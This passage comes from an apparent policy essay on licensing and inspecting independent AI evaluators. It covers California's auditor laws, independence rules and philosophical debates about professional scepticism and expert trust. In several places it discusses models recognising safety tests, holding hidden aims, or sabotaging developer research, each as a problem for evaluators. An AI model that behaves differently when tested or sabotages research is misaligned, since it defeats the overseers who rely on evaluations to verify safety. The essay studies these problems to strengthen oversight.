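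From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that registered auditors may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the developer in the previous 12 months. AEF-1's employment question covers only simultaneous work. The 12-month rule would close part of that gap, but it would still allow an auditor to assess a former employer's other teams.

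SB 813's wording on independence closely follows the European Code but leaves out the word "financial". An IVO must have no operational or management dependence on the company it assesses, but it may accept payment from that company at market rates, provided that the payment does not depend on the result. The bill also has the state consider whether the IVO keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgement. This is close to the usual arrangement in financial audit and has the same weakness, because the client chooses who gets the fee.

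The state's Government Operations Agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how to grant, suspend and end IVO status. Grounds for suspension will include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports, poor records and weak cybersecurity. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding or governance, but SB 813 does not require it to submit its audits. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so an inspector could review them if the state appointed one. On 18 September, Newsom ordered the state to meet some of the deadlines in both laws about a year early.

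A developer might volunteer for an audit because it could help them in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This possible protection encourages developers to get audited, but also to look for the most lenient auditor whose work a court would accept.

SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing audit and assurance standards where practicable, and AB 1405 has auditors refer to such standards in their written procedures. Although SB 813 does not mention professional scepticism, the agency could therefore make it a duty for California's AI auditors without further legislation by adopting it from those standards.

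| | Audit of a US listed company | European Code | California's laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an outside check compulsory? | Yes | Yes for developers that sign, with two exceptions | No |
| Who counts as independent? | Someone who meets detailed limits on shares, services, jobs and fees | Someone with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer | Someone with no interest likely to impair objectivity; payment allowed if it does not depend on the result |
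| Who can see the evidence? | PCAOB inspectors | The AI Office, through the developer's report | The auditor keeps it for ten years |
| What can happen to a careless evaluator? | Fines, a ban, lawsuits | No penalty in the Code | Loss of IVO status |
| Is scepticism a duty? | Yes | No | Only if the state adopts it from audit standards |

Supporters expect compulsory audits to follow. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that California's laws were a first step in building the infrastructure for such audits. Newsom's order also raises the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier developers. This would give the state a say over embedded evaluators, who now work on the developers' terms.

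### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed in September is not legally binding. According to NPR, the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions and values, and to have an outside "auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. Auditors and evaluators do different jobs, so a company could probably keep this promise by hiring one group to examine a small part of its work. Nobody has to publish rules on who counts as independent, and NPR notes that evaluators still have no uniform rules on this. A company could hire a friendly evaluator, disclose the relationship and still keep its pledge, though it might face action under consumer protection law if it falsely claimed to have an independent auditor.

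A separate federal process examines models' hacking abilities. Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set a classified standard and decide which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch the agency's mistakes. She suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on developers for money. These centres would be less independent of the government, however, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

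The PCAOB both sets standards and checks whether firms meet them. But the SEC has to approve those standards and can reduce or cancel the PCAOB's penalties, and firms can take the SEC to court. An inspectorate for AI evaluators could also combine the two jobs if somebody else could overrule it.

### Inspecting the evaluators

On 27 November the AI Office invited proposals for a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks who could grade these evaluators, and gives a regulator such as the AI Office as an example. It also asks whether public grades would help, whether individual evaluators should rotate, and how to credit evaluators for work that confidentiality agreements keep secret.

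That last question shows why a grade based on published work would not be enough. METR removed most of its best evidence from its assessment of research at Anthropic, so readers can't judge whether it read the evidence correctly. An inspector bound by the same confidentiality rules could pick finished evaluations at random, open the files, and check whether the evidence supported the conclusions and whether the team had followed up contradictions. The inspector could then publish an opinion on the work without revealing Anthropic's secrets.

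Some proposals, such as Brundage and colleagues' accreditation system, focus on who may enter the field. Uuk wants a public register of evaluators who have worked with the AI Office, and wants the Commission to dismiss any appointed expert whose independence is compromised. Accreditation, like the certificates held by Gujarat's pollution auditors, shows at most that an organisation is able to do good work. An inspection can show whether the organisation has done so.

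Inspections also need penalties large enough to deter violations. Suppose an evaluator can save $40,000 by skipping a set of tests. If inspectors examine one evaluation in ten and notice a skipped test 80% of the time, the chance of being caught is 8%. A fine would have to exceed $500,000 to make skipping the tests unprofitable, and a small nonprofit might be unable to pay that. Banning the evaluator would be a stronger deterrent, but if only three organisations can assess a model's hidden aims, a regulator would hesitate to remove one. Audit regulators face a similar problem because Andersen's collapse left only four very large firms. A regulator could instead ban the individuals responsible, or publish the failure and recheck all of the evaluator's work for the next two years at the evaluator's expense.

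### Making evaluation a profession

An inspector needs to know what competent work looks like, and people in the field do not fully agree on this. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, draws on interviews with 15 practitioners and experts on AI assurance, standards and training. The interviewees agreed that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, an understanding of the law and experience of managing risk, but they disagreed about how much of each is needed and who should award certificates.

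They also doubted that certificates would solve the main problems, since certified people might still work in very different ways. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, so that someone who audits hiring software does not need the same certificate as someone who tests whether models can help with biological weapons. This seems right for frontier AI, where a single exam would probably test general knowledge that matters little in either job. The interviews covered AI assurance as a whole, and 15 people cannot represent the industry.

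Two of their recommendations could conflict. One is for the industry to develop an ethical culture and strong professional norms. The other is for standards and training to show how assurance supports clients' business priorities as well as accountability, because companies may have no other reason to buy assurance that the law does not require. Auditors have long faced the same tension. An evaluator trained to see her work as helping the client enter new markets may find it harder to report that a product is not ready.

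Groves and colleagues also define a third-party reviewer as one with no contract with the company under review. By that definition, the evaluators now embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI are second parties, as are most financial auditors. Groves and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is often blurred in practice, but it is useful to a regulator because a contract usually gives the developer some control over access and publication, even when the developer pays nothing.

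### The case against licensing early

Business groups opposed California's laws, arguing that the state was acting too soon. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance objected to California setting its own rules while national and international standards were still developing. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of AB 1405 "premature". She argued that the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, so a register would encourage audits of uneven quality and create distrust. Both groups represent companies that might have to pay for audits, but OpenAI, which might also have to pay, supported both laws.

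Bennett has a point about the standards. If the state had written detailed rules in 2024, it might have required tests that models can now recognise, and evaluators would have had to keep running them. Some people Groves and colleagues interviewed already felt that standards limited what assurance could achieve. Before McKesson & Robbins, an auditor could likewise meet the accepted standards without counting any stock. California's provision on lawsuits makes the danger worse, because a developer could get credit in court for passing an outdated test.

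SB 813 tries to avoid this by letting each applicant propose its own methods and by requiring the state to review its criteria regularly. These reviews will help only if the reviewers are willing to drop methods that established IVOs have invested in. The working groups that advise the state must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know the methods well, but their employers may prefer tests that their models already pass.

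Licensing could also favour large firms. If registration, secure record-keeping and legal advice cost an evaluator $150,000 a year, they would take 7.5% of a small nonprofit's $2 million income, but only 0.15% of the $100 million income of a consultancy's AI business. The nonprofit may be the one that invents the next evaluation method, while the consultancy is more likely to sell other services to the developer it evaluates. A state could reduce the problem by charging fees in proportion to income and paying for secure storage that small evaluators could share.

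The state could also regulate how evaluators behave before it regulates how they test. Without waiting for a mature science of evaluation, it could require them to declare job discussions, keep complete files, record contradictory evidence and say which questions they could not answer. An inspector could check all of these now. The state could leave the choice of tests open, ask evaluators to justify the ones they used, and withdraw approval from any test once researchers had shown that models could reliably recognise it as a test.

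## Philosophical objections to a professional duty of doubt

An inspector can check whether an evaluator kept complete files and disclosed any discussions about future employment. Audit standards also require a questioning mind, and philosophers have given reasons to wonder whether anyone can have a duty to doubt. Others have asked how much evidence should satisfy a sceptical evaluator, and why outsiders should trust her when she is satisfied.

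### Doubting on command

Suppose the partner in charge of the pump maker's audit has known the finance director for ten years and believes she is honest. Under AS 1000, the partner must not assume that the director is honest. But the partner cannot drop the belief just because a standard requires it, any more than she could make herself believe that the warehouse she is standing in does not exist.

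In 1988, the philosopher William Alston argued that people cannot have duties about what to believe, because nobody can have a duty to do something unless she can choose whether to do it, and people do not have enough control over their beliefs. He was attacking the view that a justified belief is one that a person is permitted to hold, which implies that such duties exist. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011), a Harvard seminar handout, sets out his argument.

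Alston considered several kinds of control that people might have over their beliefs. People can raise an arm simply by deciding to, but nobody can decide to believe something obviously false. Where the truth is unclear, a person who seems to choose a belief is usually doing something else, such as adopting a working hypothesis. People can look for more evidence, just as they can open a door by pushing it, but doing so does not let them choose the belief they end up with. They could also try to change a belief over several months, as they might lose weight, by reading only one side of a question and avoiding anyone who disagrees. Alston thought such methods very rarely produce the intended belief.

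The best reply is that audit standards mostly govern how auditors inquire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* distinguishes direct from indirect voluntary control. Nobody can play an instrument just by deciding to, but people can choose to learn one. Likewise, the partner can choose to write to the bank, ask a colleague who has never met the finance director to read the file, and wait a day before signing. These steps may change her belief. Even if they don't, she can adopt the working hypothesis that somebody has inflated sales and plan her tests around it, and the presumption of fraud risk in revenue requires little more than that.

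Alston considered a version of this reply, in which a belief is unjustified if someone holds it only because she neglected a duty to inquire. He objected that a person might fulfil all such duties and still form her beliefs in a way unlikely to lead to the truth. This may be a problem for a theory of justified belief, but auditing standards already accept that a properly conducted audit can miss fraud. A regulator can discipline the partner for not writing to the bank without deciding whether her belief was justified in Alston's sense.

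Philosophers also dispute his main argument. *Epistemic norms without voluntary control* (2009) claims that it rests on a simple mistake. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* points out that similar reasoning would show nobody ever has a reason to believe anything, which suggests something is wrong with the principle that duties require voluntary control.

Alston's argument still gives a reason not to rely on instructions to be sceptical. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, auditors leaned towards whichever side they were told had hired them, and they could not have corrected this just by deciding to. An audit firm therefore has to control who works on an audit as well as what they do.

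### Doubt that evidence can settle

Professional scepticism also differs from the philosophical kind. Descartes imagined a powerful demon who deceived him about everything he perceived. No evidence could rule the demon out, because the demon could have faked it. An auditor who reasoned like this would never sign an opinion. When an ordinary auditor doubts that a customer owes the pump maker $50,000, a direct reply from the customer confirming the debt, followed by a payment in January, would normally satisfy her.

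Evaluators of AI models can slip from testable doubt into philosophical doubt. An evaluator may reasonably suspect that a model recognised a test it passed. She can investigate by making the test more realistic, reading the model's internal states and comparing its behaviour in real use. Her doubt becomes philosophical if nothing bad appears and she says the model must have recognised all of these checks too, when she would have said so whatever the results were.

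An evaluator can guard against doubt that no evidence could settle by writing down beforehand which results would satisfy her. Sometimes nobody can yet produce those results, perhaps because the tools for reading a model's internal states are too crude. Her doubt would still be professional, since better tools could settle it. But she should tell readers that she lacks the evidence for a conclusion and say what would supply it.

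### Who decides how much evidence is enough

Evidence alone does not determine when an evaluator should be satisfied. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that since no scientific hypothesis is completely verified, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that question.

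The acceptable probability of danger depends on the costs of each mistake. Suppose that holding back a safe model would cost $50 million and releasing a dangerous one would cost $5 billion. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost only if the probability of danger is below 50 ÷ 5,050, or about 1%. If releasing a dangerous model would cost only $500 million, the threshold rises to 50 ÷ 550, or about 9%. Two evaluators could therefore agree that a clean test leaves a 6.3% chance of a dangerous tendency but disagree about whether that is low enough, because they assume different costs.

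One response is that the evaluator should report the 6.3% and let somebody else decide. Rudner replied that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that this is the probability, so the scientist still has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough. His reply is not fully convincing, because the evaluator could report a range and explain her uncertainty. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right about Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly on the basis of how they have to communicate. An evaluator who must choose between "unlikely" and "very unlikely" in a minister's summary has to decide whether it would be worse to overstate the probability or to understate it.

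Researchers also make value judgements long before they reach a conclusion. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, and Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, traces it through studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats given dioxin. Pathologists have examined the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990. They counted a different number of tumours on the same slides each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review could not agree on how to classify some growths, so they voted, and called four votes out of seven a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after their review.

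A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then protect the public too little, while one who calls them all malignant will raise false alarms, and industry may pay for unnecessary controls. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally help, but slides from the two higher doses also showed liver damage that they could recognise. Larger studies would reduce both kinds of error, but even a study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

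Evaluators face the same choice when they decide how to count partial answers, and in the safeguard example that choice made the difference between 99% and 96%. Somebody has already made it by the time a regulator reads the rate. Douglas uses this point against philosophers who want the users of science to weigh the consequences of error, since users never hear about most of the judgements behind a result. She adds that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable consequences of being wrong.

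Douglas's argument shows that evaluators cannot avoid value judgements, but not that their values should prevail. The developer has an even weaker claim to decide, because it earns the revenue from a release while strangers could suffer most of the harm. When the public bears the harm, a body that answers to the public should decide how much risk is acceptable. In a precedent from Douglas's paper, American regulators set the acceptable lifetime risk of cancer from DNA-damaging chemicals at one in a million. A regulator of AI would also have to weigh what the public loses if good models come out late.

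A threshold like one in a million would be little use for most AI risks, since nobody has the base rates to show that a model meets it. A regulator could instead say which mistake is worse for each type of harm. It might require evaluators to count partial answers as failures in tests on biological weapons, but not in tests on minor fraud. Until then, evaluators could report the result both ways, as 96% and 99%, and explain which choices made the most difference.

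### Trusting experts nobody can check

Most people affected by an evaluator's judgement cannot check it. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that trusting an expert can still be rational. He describes a layperson who lacks the evidence for a claim, could not collect it, and might not understand it if she saw it. She can still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for it. If she insisted on judging everything for herself, most of her beliefs would be crude and poorly tested.

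Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows it.

She can ask a second expert about the first, but Hardwig points out that this only extends her reliance on experts. The bank relies on the pump maker's auditor, whose files the PCAOB inspects under SEC supervision, and someone could always ask who checks the SEC. He argues that the belief at the end of such a chain is sound only if the chain leads back to someone who has the evidence.

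That condition raises a difficulty for METR's Hugging Face investigation. Readers of the report rely on three investigators, who relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. Some of the report's conclusions about what the attacking agents were thinking may therefore rest on a model's reading of evidence that no person has read in full.

One way to end the regress is to repeat the original measurements, as the back-checks in Gujarat did, instead of adding another person to review the reports. Later events can also show whether a claim was right, as when the pump maker's customers pay their debts, but a rare or hidden fault in a model may go unnoticed until it has done harm.

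Each further layer of checking also brings smaller returns. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 evaluation reports are misleading, and that each layer of inspectors independently catches 80% of those that reach it. The first layer leaves 40 misleading reports and the second leaves eight. A third would catch only six or seven more, for the same effort as the first. At some point the money is better spent on improving the evaluations, or on checks of a different kind in case the inspectors all miss the same problems.

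Experts' checks on each other can also be circular. Hardwig observes that an expert's bias matters less to her peers, who can test her arguments, than to laypeople, who cannot. Laypeople therefore have reason to ask whether the expert has an interest in the answer. This helps explain why professions publish rules on independence, which laypeople can understand even if they cannot assess the work. Redactions limit such testing by peers. When Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence, other evaluators had to read the assessment much as laypeople do.

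In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to judge experts: how well they argue, how many other experts agree with them, what credentials they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. He warned that agreement adds little if some experts follow others. Several AI evaluators share advisers and funders, which is a reason to apply that warning to them. A record of correct predictions would be better evidence, but evaluators have not had time to build one.

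How far to defer to an expert also depends on the question. Hardwig thinks an expert's view is more likely to be right when long study is an effective way to find the answer. An experienced evaluator deserves deference on how often a classifier blocks requests. Nobody has yet shown that experience helps much in detecting whether a model has hidden aims, so an evaluator's confidence about that should carry less weight.

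### Ritual and legitimacy

Checking can also become an end in itself. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power described how auditing spread through British public life, including hospitals, schools and universities. He argued that auditors often examined an organisation's systems for controlling its work rather than the work itself, and that organisations reshaped themselves to be easy to audit. The public could end up reassured but poorly informed. Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint about audits of military safety cases.

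The philosopher Onora O'Neill extended the criticism to trust in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, arguing that detailed targets and reporting requirements distract professionals from their real work and may deepen the distrust they are supposed to cure. She wanted "intelligent accountability", in which institutions have some freedom to govern themselves and account for their work to people with the time and experience to judge it. She thought people should try to trust those who deserve it, and that greater openness helps little unless it reduces deception.

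Suppose an embedded evaluator has to spend two of her five working days each week completing a 60-item checklist. The developer's staff soon learn to have the 60 required documents ready. On Thursday she notices an odd training run that no item covers, but she has to finish the checklist by Friday. An inspector who judged her work by counting completed checklists would think it excellent.

The reply to this objection is that it supports better checking. After the McKesson & Robbins scandal, auditors began to count stock, which got them closer to the facts than relying on managers' statements had. O'Neill also wanted professionals to answer for their work. An inspector could apply her idea by tracing two or three findings back to the transcripts and asking the evaluator what she would have examined with another week.

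Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction argue that outside evaluations lend developers legitimacy without restraining them, since the developer decides what to do about a bad result. In their view, evaluators also shift the burden of proof, because the developer may carry on until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. The public may take an evaluator's silence about the larger danger as reassurance. They also object that evaluations take money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for binding laws.

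Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, an early account of how the organisation hoped to do good, concedes that audits could do more harm than good by creating false confidence, and that developers might use them as "fig leaves". It adds that developers might do less safety work of their own or use auditors as a legal shield after an accident, and that auditors might flatter developers for fear of losing income.

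Apollo Research still expected audits to have a net benefit. It proposed careful wording, better methods, licences for auditors, and having regulators choose the auditor. It also argued that audits can give policymakers evidence for stricter rules and that even an imperfect audit reduces risk if it finds some faults. But it saw "not much point in doing audits" if nothing followed from them, and it assumed that laws would eventually require both outside audits and action on worrying results.

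Those assumptions are only partly true so far. Developers that sign the European Code must normally have outside evaluations, but California's laws do not require audits, and OpenAI chose the assessors it admitted in November, including Apollo. By Apollo's own early reasoning, its present work lacks an important protection. But the critics overlook some benefits. Government testers have found faults that developers fixed before release, and legislators may find it easier to require evaluations if competent evaluators already exist.

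Evaluators can influence who bears the burden of proof through the wording of their conclusions. "We found no evidence that the model is dangerous" leaves the public to prove that it is. METR wrote in May that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, which left Anthropic with more to prove. To measure how much legitimacy an evaluation lends, researchers could show people the same safety claim with and without an evaluator's name, and with each kind of wording, then ask how safe they think the model is.

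### Doubt in both directions

Critics say some evaluators are too gentle with developers, but others may be too ready to find danger. Many people enter the field because they expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and publicity and like-minded donors may encourage them to find signs of one. Apollo Research acknowledged that auditors have an incentive to lobby for more regulation, whether or not it is good. It thought this would do little harm because AI had too few rules at the time. That may have been true, but Apollo stood to gain from more rules, so it was not the best judge of whether there were too few.

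False alarms also do harm. An evaluator who wrongly reports that a model sabotages its developer's research could delay a useful product and send safety staff after the wrong problem. People may also take the next warning less seriously. Evaluators should therefore scrutinize their own alarming results as closely as the developer's reassuring ones.

Suppose a scoring program reads 1,000 transcripts and marks 40 as sabotage. An evaluator who expects danger might search the other 960 for missed cases and publish the 40 without rereading them. One who trusts the developer might recheck the 40 and leave the 960 unread. A fair procedure would have two people read all 40 and a random sample of the 960, using the same written definition and without knowing the program's verdicts. If they find 12 clear cases and 18 borderline ones among the 40, and no sabotage in the sample, the evaluator could report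 a rate of between 1.2% and 3%, counting the unread transcripts as clean, and say how many cases the sample might have missed.

This symmetry is compatible with presumptive doubt as long as the presumption applies to whoever makes a claim. A developer that says its model is safe must support that claim, and an evaluator who replies that the model is dangerous must support hers. When the evidence settles neither claim, the evaluator should say so, as an auditor does by disclaiming an opinion.

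Symmetrical doubt does not require the same action in both cases. A regulator might reasonably delay a release on a 5% chance of catastrophe, because a wrong release could do far more harm than a wrong delay. That decision should come after the evaluator has read the transcripts. If the evaluator counts every ambiguous transcript as sabotage because a catastrophe would be so terrible, and the regulator then sets a cautious threshold for the same reason, they have allowed for the same harm twice. The evaluator can avoid this by reporting borderline cases separately or by telling the regulator which way they were resolved.

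Evaluators could write the rule into their standards by adopting the IAASB fact sheet's version of the ban on biased evidence, which applies in both directions. A colleague who expects little danger could write the case against an alarming finding before publication, just as Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to write the case against a reassuring one. Evaluators could also record their forecasts before each test and publish them with the results. Over several years, readers could then see who had predicted too much danger and who had predicted too little.
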